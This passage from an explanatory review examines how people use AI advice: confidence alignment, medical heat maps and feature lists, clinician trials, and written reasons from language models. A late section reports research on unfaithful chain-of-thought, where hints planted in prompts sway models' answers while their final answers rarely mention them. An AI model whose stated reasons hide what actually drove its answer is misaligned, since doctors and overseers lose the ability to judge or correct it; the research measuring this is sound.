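An aligned aid may be easier to learn to use. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) work out how much easier it could be in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Suppose the dispatcher has four levels of confidence and the aid has ten. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right decision for each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each of her own levels, such as "when I'm fairly doubtful, send a crew if the aid shows more than 70%".

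They measure learning by regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let *H* be the number of human confidence levels, *B* the number of AI levels and *T* the number of decisions. Without alignment, any learner can face a problem in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(*HBT*). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(*HT* log *T*). This bound doesn't depend on *B*, so a more finely graded AI score no longer makes learning harder.

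The researchers ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except on the income task, algorithms that exploited alignment had lower regret than one that did not assume it, even though alignment was never perfect. The algorithms that exploited alignment needed only the weaker condition that, for each level of human confidence, the chance of the outcome rose with the AI's score. Nobody has shown that people learn this way.

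The proof also assumes that the learner always finds out what the right decision was. A dispatcher may learn from the hospital whether a caller had a heart attack, no matter which crew she sent. But as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, a doctor who withholds a treatment never sees whether it would have worked.

### When the user's confidence moves

The repair depends on a person's confidence meaning the same thing as it did when the developers collected their data. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this meaning may change. In the study, 270 people predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, in three stages of 40 questions each. A person's confidence meant how sure they were of their own answer. People worked alone in the first and third stages, and saw an AI's answers and confidence in the second. The AI was right on 80% of the second-stage questions,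 with an average confidence of 80.4%. Without its help, people were right about 64% of the time.

The gap between people's average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second stage. In the third stage, after the AI was removed, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than in the first. People's accuracy didn't change significantly. The gap shrank whether the AI advised, shared the decision or decided by itself while people watched. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and with this feedback the gap in the third stage no longer differed significantly from the gap in the first.

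In the first stage, people who were more confident were slightly more often right (a correlation of 0.17). In the second, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards the AI's made it less accurate. By the third stage, the correlation between confidence and being right had disappeared. When the AI served as an adviser, people with less accurate confidence took less of its correct advice and made more final errors, though this link is only correlational.

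Every participant saw the AI, so the study can't fully separate its influence from the effect of practice. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so, which practice wouldn't explain. But people who score unusually high on a first measurement tend to score lower on the next one anyway. A comparison group that never saw the AI's confidence would have shown how much people's confidence changed without its influence.

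If the drift is real, the mathematics of human-alignment still holds, but a repaired score can go out of date. Suppose the dispatcher says "very sure" about 100 calls a month and is right on 90 of them, and the developers fit the score to that record. After months of working with a confident aid, she also says "very sure" about another 100 calls a month and is right on 60 of them. She is now right on 75% of the calls she is "very sure" about, but the software still uses 90%. The developers would have to refit the score regularly, and each refitted score might shift her confidence again. If her confidence stopped tracking her accuracy altogether, collecting it would not improve the aid's advice.

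Quick feedback might slow the drift, and it also let the assembly-line workers learn when Marvin was wrong, but many high-stakes jobs offer little of it.

### From games to experts at work

The proof that a calibrated score can mislead makes no assumption about expertise, so it applies to surgeons as much as to card players. But it shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are in hospitals or control rooms. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't apply to a controller choosing among several safe turns.

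The findings about how people learn are harder to apply outside the laboratory. The assembly-line worker who needed about 45 rounds to understand small circles got feedback after every round, and the machine's weakness never changed. Patriot crews met so few missiles in 2003 that they could not have learnt their system's error boundary by trial and error.

Expertise could make it easier or harder to tell when the machine is wrong. Bansal and colleagues designed their game so that expertise wouldn't help. But an experienced doctor may see from the patient that a recommendation is wrong without knowing anything about the software. She may also be more attached to her first opinion than someone guessing the colour of a card. Li and colleagues say they don't know whether confidence would drift in the same way in riskier or more specialised work, such as reading medical images.

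Part of the theory is nevertheless easy to check in the workplace. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest recording people's confidence along with the outcomes, then measuring how well different AI models are aligned with that confidence. An ambulance service that already keeps the aid's scores and the hospital's diagnoses would only need to add the dispatcher's own estimate, entered before she sees the score. Data from a few thousand calls might show whether her service has the problem shown in the first table, before anyone changes the software.

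## Heat maps and feature lists shown to doctors

The apartment-price experiment did not settle whether trained people, who have more to lose by missing a mistake, would use explanations better. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of clinicians, mostly with heat maps over medical images and feature lists that rank facts about the patient.

### How a program draws a heat map

The most common method, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 of the 51 studies that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* It works on networks that pass a picture through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer produces a coarse grid that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the picture.

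To explain why a network diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the program takes four steps:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network and records the score for pneumonia.
2. For each detector, it calculates how much that score would change if the detector responded slightly more strongly, averaged over the grid. The result is the detector's weight.
3. For each part of the picture, it multiplies every detector's response by that detector's weight and adds up the results. Negative totals count as zero.
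4. It stretches the grid of totals over the X-ray and colours the highest ones red.

Suppose one detector responds to hazy patches, a sign of pneumonia, and has a weight of 2. Another responds to thin bone and has a weight of 3. In the lower lung their responses are 0.5 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 1.3. At the shoulder they are 0 and 0.9, for a total of 2.7, so the shoulder is the reddest area on the map. The doctor can see that the shoulder is red, but not that the network reacted to thin bone there. In a real network, possibly nobody knows what the network reacted to, because few detectors correspond to such a clearly defined feature.

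A heat map shows which part of an image affected a network's diagnosis, but not which feature in that part. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If a map marks the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the network used it. But the network may have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area, if those often appeared beside melanomas in its training images.

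### How a program computes a feature list

Suppose a model recommends an insulin dose based on a patient's high blood sugar and weak kidneys. The program can hide either fact by replacing it with an average value, then check what the model recommends.

| Facts the model receives | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 units |
| High blood sugar only | 9 |
| Weak kidneys only | 5 |
| Both | 7 |

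Blood sugar raises the dose by 3 units if the program adds it first (9 − 6) and by 2 if it adds it second (7 − 5), so its average contribution is +2.5. Weak kidneys lower the dose by 1 unit if they come first and by 2 if they come second, for an average of −1.5. The two contributions add up to the whole change from 6 units to 7. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the contributions from a sample of them.

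The two averages don't show that weak kidneys matter more when blood sugar is high. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a variant that gives each pair of facts its own entry. In this example, the entries would be +3 for blood sugar, −1 for weak kidneys and −1 for the combination.

A heat map or feature list describes the model, which may be wrong about the patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a system that predicted deaths in intensive care. One of its strongest predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. A feature list can show that the model used the visit, but the doctor has to realise that priests come because someone already thinks the patient is dying, and that the prediction would fail if visiting habits changed.

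### A model that followed the patient's age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations would alert clinicians to this kind of flaw. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, they randomly assigned hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see an AI's predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231).

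The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they diagnosed two patients without help, as a baseline, and then six with the AI. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age in the X-ray, such as low bone density.

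Clinicians diagnosed correctly 73% of the time without AI help, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Advice from a sound model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% when it came with explanations. Advice from a biased model without explanations lowered it to 61.7%.

Explanations exposed the irrelevant cue but did not help clinicians recover from that drop, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In an example published by Michigan Engineering, the heat map for a patient without pneumonia clearly marked areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

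These heat maps showed the network's bias, but the clinicians had to work out what the maps meant. Someone who sees red over the bones has to infer that the network is using bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the pneumonia score therefore deserves little weight. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to make these inferences. The participants also had only six cases in which to notice a pattern. An engineer who looked through a hundred such maps might soon have noticed that the red areas fell on the bones of the oldest patients.

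Knowing about the danger may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which incorrect advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Sánchez also assesses Dratsch and colleagues' experiment on automation bias in mammography, in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. These were specialists reading the kind of image they read every day, so generalists' difficulty with X-rays can't explain the respiratory-failure result.

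Mammography can still benefit from AI. In a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. AI could provide this benefit and still cause some errors if it is usually right, because a radiologist who relies on it would do better on most images and worse on a few. Sánchez also rates the evidence of harm as weaker. That evidence comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large the effect is in practice or how long it lasts.

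### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

If doctors fail to interpret heat maps, a system could interpret them itself. Chanda and colleagues tried this with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that in its early stages is hard to tell from a harmless mole. They asked 14 dermatologists to mark 3,611 magnified photographs with the features that justified each diagnosis, such as black dots at the edge or thick branched lines. They then trained a network to find those features and to diagnose melanoma whenever it found at least two. The screen named and outlined each feature. The team chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heat maps covered the lesion.

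In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identified correctly.

| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 66.2% |
| With the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| With diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

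The first improvement was statistically significant and the second was not. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave explanations. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63% without, though this difference could be due to chance.

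In the last phase, the screen also showed the AI's calibrated confidence, but the clinicians' trust did not depend on it. On a scale from 1 to 10, their trust ratings averaged 6.95 for confident diagnoses and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions significantly changed their doses, but adding a simple feature list gave the suggestions no more influence. Doctors who said the list was more useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it. Hospitals that choose such tools by asking doctors whether they like the explanations may therefore not learn whether the explanations affect prescriptions.

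### Why accuracy rose in 2025

The next skin-cancer study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), got a better result. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a statistically significant rise. The gain averages less than half an image per dermatologist, and while 34 people improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

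The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. The AI was somewhat more accurate, with 86.5% balanced accuracy on its test images compared with 81% for the earlier version. It also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the earlier version listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The last reason is the most useful to designers, since a short explanation that is usually correct is easier to read and less likely to mislead. But all three changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

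The order of the sessions may also have affected the results. Every dermatologist first saw the images with AI advice alone, then saw the same images with explanations added at least two weeks later. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which is a fair reply to the concern that the dermatologists recalled particular lesions. But the dermatologists may still have been more used to the task or more attentive the second time. Randomizing the order would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

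The difference between the two studies' results may also be due to chance. The explanations added 0.9 points in 2024 and 2.8 points in 2025. The reported significance tests imply a standard error of roughly one point for each figure, so both studies could have measured the same modest benefit. In the part of the 2025 study that used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the 25 dermatologists improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, but that gain was not significant by itself.

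Some of the improvement probably came from following the AI more. Among the 753 diagnoses analysed for eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. If the AI was right in all 14 extra agreements, that would add 1.9 points. Assuming the other diagnoses followed the same pattern, the rest of the gain would have to come from choosing better when to disagree. Neither study gives any sign that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone. The AI had scored higher on its test images than the doctors did with its help, though the comparison is rough because the doctors saw only a sample of such images.

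Eye-tracking showed that, with explanations, dermatologists' eyes stopped an average of 22.7 times per image when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 times when they agreed. It makes sense for doctors to look harder when they disagree, but it also means they look less closely when they and the AI make the same error.

To make the AI more accurate, the researchers had changed how it reached its diagnosis. In 2024 the AI counted the melanoma features it had found, so the features on the screen determined the diagnosis. The 2025 network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. Both draw on the same analysis of the image, but the diagnosis no longer follows from the listed features. The newer AI is more accurate, but its explanations may be less faithful, because an explanation could in principle be sound while the diagnosis rests on something else.

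### Trust and shared reasons

The 2024 study also tested whether doctors trust an AI more when it gives the reasons they would have given. In the first phase, clinicians had chosen their own reasons for each diagnosis from a list, so the researchers could compare these with the AI's. They measured the overlap as

overlap = 2 × shared reasons ÷ (doctor's reasons + AI's reasons)

If a doctor gives three reasons, the AI gives two and they share one, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between a dermatologist and the AI, and 0.28 between two dermatologists. Both figures are low, and the AI agreed with dermatologists about as much as they agreed with each other.

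When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust rose with the overlap (correlation 0.23). This link is about as weak as the one McVay and colleagues found between medics' priorities and their trust. When both diagnosed a harmless mole, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). Chanda and colleagues think this is because the AI's most common reason for calling something a mole was "melanoma simulator", a label for moles that resemble melanomas. One annotator had used it for most of the moles in the training images, and many participants disagreed with that label.

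Clinicians' trust in the AI depended far more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis than on whether its reasons matched theirs. Their trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't.

The researchers acknowledge that teaching a network to use dermatologists' reasons may make it lose the ability to recognise patterns that people don't see. They think this trade-off is worthwhile in safety-critical work because doctors can check a familiar reason, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. But in a 2024 study, being able to check the AI's reasons did not make clinicians measurably better at rejecting its mistakes.

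### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

The insulin study by He and colleagues directly tested whether the content of an explanation matters. Eight clinicians in China recommended doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with both the AI's dose and a feature list. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | Average error | Confidence (1 to 10) |
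|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With dose and feature list | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced errors compared with working alone, but the feature list did not significantly improve on the dose alone. Confidence went up at each step.

For ten cases, the researchers then secretly replaced the feature lists with faulty ones. They shuffled the facts and contributions so that, for example, one fact's contribution appeared beside another fact, and experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The recommended dose stayed the same. The explanations now helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for the four junior clinicians.

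This suggests that clinicians read the lists, because if the lists had helped only by looking technical, shuffled lists would have helped just as much. But with ten cases and eight clinicians, the test involved at most 80 decisions. He and colleagues also measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who became less confident after seeing a nonsensical list but still chose the right dose would lose points, even though her doubt was reasonable. The study therefore shows that bad explanations reduce the measured benefit, but not how much they affect the accuracy of the doses.

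How the team improved its good explanations raises another problem. Doctors reviewed early lists and objected to entries that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar afterwards had risen. In the list, this combination had a negative contribution, as if it were a reason for less insulin. The researchers added a rule that made such contributions positive. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the entries fully correct, up from 52.5%.

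However, the rule changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. The negative entry may have come from an error in estimating the contributions, which the rule corrected, or the model may really have lowered the dose for a bad reason, in which case the rule removed the evidence. He and colleagues measured correctness against medical knowledge, so their scores can't distinguish these cases. A doctor would find the improved list more convincing in either case.

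### Who benefits from an explanation

Findings differ on whether explanations help less experienced doctors more. In the insulin study, junior clinicians' accuracy improved significantly with the full system, while senior clinicians' hardly changed. In the 2024 skin-cancer study, clinicians with the most experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely examined such images lost accuracy when explanations were added. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues found no link between experience and the effect of explanations, but they measured experience in years in the profession, whereas participants in the 2024 study reported how regularly they used the technique.

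A possible reason is that the explanations required different knowledge. A junior doctor already knows what blood sugar and kidney function are, and a list can remind her to consider them. The words "thick reticular lines" help only someone who can recognise such lines. But the insulin study had four clinicians in each group, so the contrast may not be replicated.

### Fifty-one studies of medical images

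The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers a broader range of evidence, up to November 2025. Of the studies that measured each outcome explicitly, 24 of 33 found that explanations increased trust and 23 of 34 found that they improved decisions. The second figure probably overstates how much explanations help, so it may not outweigh the disappointing results of 2023 and 2024.

In one of the trials with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the six-point rise, and the 0.8 that came with the heat map was not statistically significant, but the review counts the whole rise as a benefit of a system with explanations. A study that compares AI with explanations to no AI will usually show a benefit if the AI is accurate, even if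 the explanations add nothing.

Most of the studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Two of those eight had discouraging results. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made their diagnoses less accurate. In the other, 45 emergency doctors used an AI with heat maps during real shifts. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

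Explanations that do more than mark a region tend to give more encouraging results. Some use the doctor's own concepts, as the skin-cancer system does, and others show similar past cases. In one study, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The recent work changes the earlier picture slightly, because a well-chosen explanation can probably add two or three percentage points to the accuracy of doctors who already have an AI's advice, at least when that advice is mostly right.

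Explanations make much less difference when the advice is wrong. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting errors. Two found that they helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies where explanations made things worse, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Both systems that helped were designed specifically to prevent uncritical acceptance. One made the advice harder to accept without thought, and the other gave doctors contrasting explanations to choose between.

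## Written reasons from language models

A heat map shows a doctor where to look, but she has to work out what the network found there. A language model can describe the finding in a sentence. It might write that the lower left lung is hazy, that haziness with a fever suggests pneumonia, and that the heart is a normal size, which makes heart failure less likely. She can check each step of this argument against the X-ray and what she knows.

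A doctor can also ask the model questions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors could consult GPT-4 about a patient with chest pain. One asked why the model had left out a class of heart drugs. Another told it why a drug seemed unsafe and asked whether that was correct.

Written reasons of this kind contain claims about the patient and about medicine, which a doctor can check. They also appear to describe how the model reached its answer, but she has no way to verify that description. The reasons could therefore be useful to her as an argument for the answer even if they describe the model's process inaccurately.

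### One diagnosis, five candidates or a chain of thought

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan per case. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4, including its mistakes, in one of three formats. The first was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five candidate diagnoses, most likely first, each with a brief justification. The third was a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

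| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five candidates | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

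For the list, agreement means agreeing with the first candidate. The figures are ranges because agreement differed between cases with a sound explanation and cases with a faulty one.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis, or about one and a half more cases out of 20. They scored 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Both differences were statistically significant, though the first only narrowly.

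This is the best result for explanations among the experiments on doctors so far, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got 16 of 20 cases right instead of 15, and that extra case could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, it had no significant advantage. They note that this second analysis excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. However, it is also the only analysis that compares the formats on the same cases with equally good advice.

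### Whether the reasoning exposed mistakes

Radiologists accepted about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning did better mainly when the model was right. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list.

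The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the steps. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis and accepted it despite the error, which would be sensible. But if they had relied on the reasoning, they should have agreed less often when it was faulty.

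The list did worst in the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong. In three of those, the correct diagnosis was second, yet radiologists mostly agreed with the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses the list left out, but not why they passed over the second one listed.

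Radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show which one worked. The radiologists had no time limit, but the dispatcher would have to decide almost as soon as she finished reading a step-by-step explanation. These explanations averaged 189 words, which takes most of a minute to read.

### Persuasive explanations for the public

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 non-experts online to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learnt whether they had been right.

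Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The mildly persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect. People relied less on the prediction when the explanation used the extreme style, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off.

The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if an explanation made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, they would gain 3.5 correct answers per 100 decisions and lose 1.5. That small net gain would disappear only if reliance on wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as reliance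 on right ones. The flat average could therefore reflect either a small benefit that the experiment couldn't detect or a noticeable decline in people's ability to tell good predictions from bad. The researchers lean towards the second reading, but they hadn't planned this analysis.

Decisions also took longer, and the times varied more, when the explanation was persuasive. Most of the slowdown came from the extreme style. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only after the last word, so the slowdown does not include the time the text took to appear.

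In *The explanation makes sense*, a 2026 study of news classification, people labelled articles with help from GPT. They tended to go along with its explanations, and their confidence rose even when GPT's label differed from the reference label. The most persuasive explanations pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article. Good explanations should cite evidence too, so readers can't protect themselves just by ignoring explanations that cite none.

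### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Doctors usually work with cases and explanations that are still incomplete. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that works while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations.

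Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a significant improvement. Their first choice was correct 47.8% of the time without it and 57% with it, but that difference could be due to chance. The assistant may help doctors more with including the right diagnosis than with ranking it first.

The study compares the whole assistant with no help, so it can't show what the written reasons contributed. The doctors working alone were also not allowed to look anything up, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

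The study's measure of overreliance is better than most because it accounts for mistakes doctors would make without the assistant. The assistant also ran in the background during the unassisted consultations, where doctors couldn't see it. When its leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who saw them gave a matching first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see them. Most of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is a warning sign, but it was not statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points.

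The radiology experiment reported no comparable baseline. Some of the radiologists who agreed with a wrong first candidate might have made the same mistake without the model, especially if the cases the model got wrong were also hard for people.

### Why the results differ

Written reasons seem to have helped the radiologists but did not help the online participants. Much of this difference may come from the design of the experiments. Marusich and colleagues used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in every style, so only the explanation varied, whereas in the radiology experiment the diagnoses varied too.

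The order of writing may also matter. The researchers told GPT-4o to give its verdict first, then explain it. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict. In the radiology experiment, the reasoning came before the diagnosis and may have improved it. If so, a doctor would get part of the benefit of a chain of thought without reading it, because the diagnosis itself would be better.

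The readers also differed in how well they could check the reasons they were given. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a blocked vessel can look at the scan. An online participant who reads that a student will pass because he is rarely absent can already see the student's absences in the table, but can't easily judge how much they matter. Written reasons may help people who can check them against something. This is only an inference from the two designs, because none of these experiments tested the same kind of explanation on both experts and novices.

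The model's accuracy also matters. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often when it was right would raise their scores. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that even the list might suit a more accurate model. But rarer mistakes could also be harder to catch. Neither experiment shows that people reject wrong advice more often when it comes with written reasons.

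How much an assistant helps may also depend on how hard the case is. In the Madrid study, the assistant raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest. Cusacovich and colleagues are right to treat this only as a lead for later research. They rated a case as hard if unassisted doctors did badly on it, but there were on average only three unassisted consultations per case. If those few doctors happened to do badly on an ordinary case, it would be rated as hard and the assistant would seem more helpful than it was.

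### The same advice for two patients

Goh and colleagues examined whether a language model's advice would widen a gap in care between patients. Half of their 50 doctors watched a white male actor describe his symptoms, and the other half watched a Black female actor follow the same script. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice.

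The doctors' scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. An earlier study that used the same videos found a gap in the opposite direction. The researchers can't explain the reversal, but they suggest the doctors may have behaved differently because someone was watching.

The result is encouraging but narrow. For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared advice whichever patient was in the video, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's stated race or gender. The study therefore shows that doctors accepted sound advice about equally for both patients, but it does not show whether they would notice biased advice. It also covers only one case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

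The advice also changed over time. In 2023 GPT-4 consistently gave the correct answer, which was to send this patient to the emergency department. Goh and colleagues found that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead. A doctor who had learnt to trust it on chest pain would have had no warning of the change.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

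If a model did treat the two patients differently, its written reasons might not mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models answering naturally worded questions can have systematic biases that their written reasoning omits. Models trained to think at length before answering did better, but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

Researchers often test for this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is some other option, which they pick at random. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably changed its answer. Researchers usually then count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor.

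Where the user looks makes a large difference. Many recent models first write a long working text, often called a thinking trace, and then a shorter answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two in several models:

| Model | Thinking traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

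These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search. The study also singles out these three models as extreme. But someone who read only their answers would almost never have learnt about the hint.

Estimates of how often reasoning is faithful also depend on the grading method. In *Lie to Me*, one automated method classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another classified 82.6% as faithful. A hospital that gets a single figure from a supplier should ask how the supplier measured it.

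*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that looking for particular words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. The objection has some force, because any explanation leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning truthfully. That is less reassuring to a user, though, if the hint changed the answer.

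### What a reader can infer

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient for a scan and writes in the letter that she suspects a blood clot. An AI system reads the letter and the scan, reports a clot, and gives reasons that mention only the scan. The radiologist now seems to have two opinions in favour of a clot. But if the system reported a clot because of the letter, it was only repeating the doctor's opinion, and the radiologist could not tell this from the written reasons.

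He can still use the reasons as an argument. If one reason is that a vessel is blocked at a certain point, he can look there, and if he sees the blockage, it doesn't matter how the system produced that reason. But he can't conclude that the letter had no effect on the system's answer, or that the answer would be the same for a similar scan with a different letter.

The hospital could find that out by running the same scans through the system with the letter removed or changed, much as researchers do with the professor's opinion. The ambulance service could test callers' addresses the same way. These tests need many cases and some time, so they are a job for the people who buy and supervise a system rather than the dispatcher during a call.

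### Explanations fitted to the reader

An explanation can also be wrong in a way that suits its reader. Yang and colleagues tested this with 167 people who predicted incomes, reoffending, and whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used those decisions to estimate which facts each person relied on. Participants then made further decisions, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation for each, and decided again.

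The prediction was always the AI's own. The researchers changed only the explanation, by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's:

criteria shown = (1 − α) × AI's criteria + α × participant's criteria

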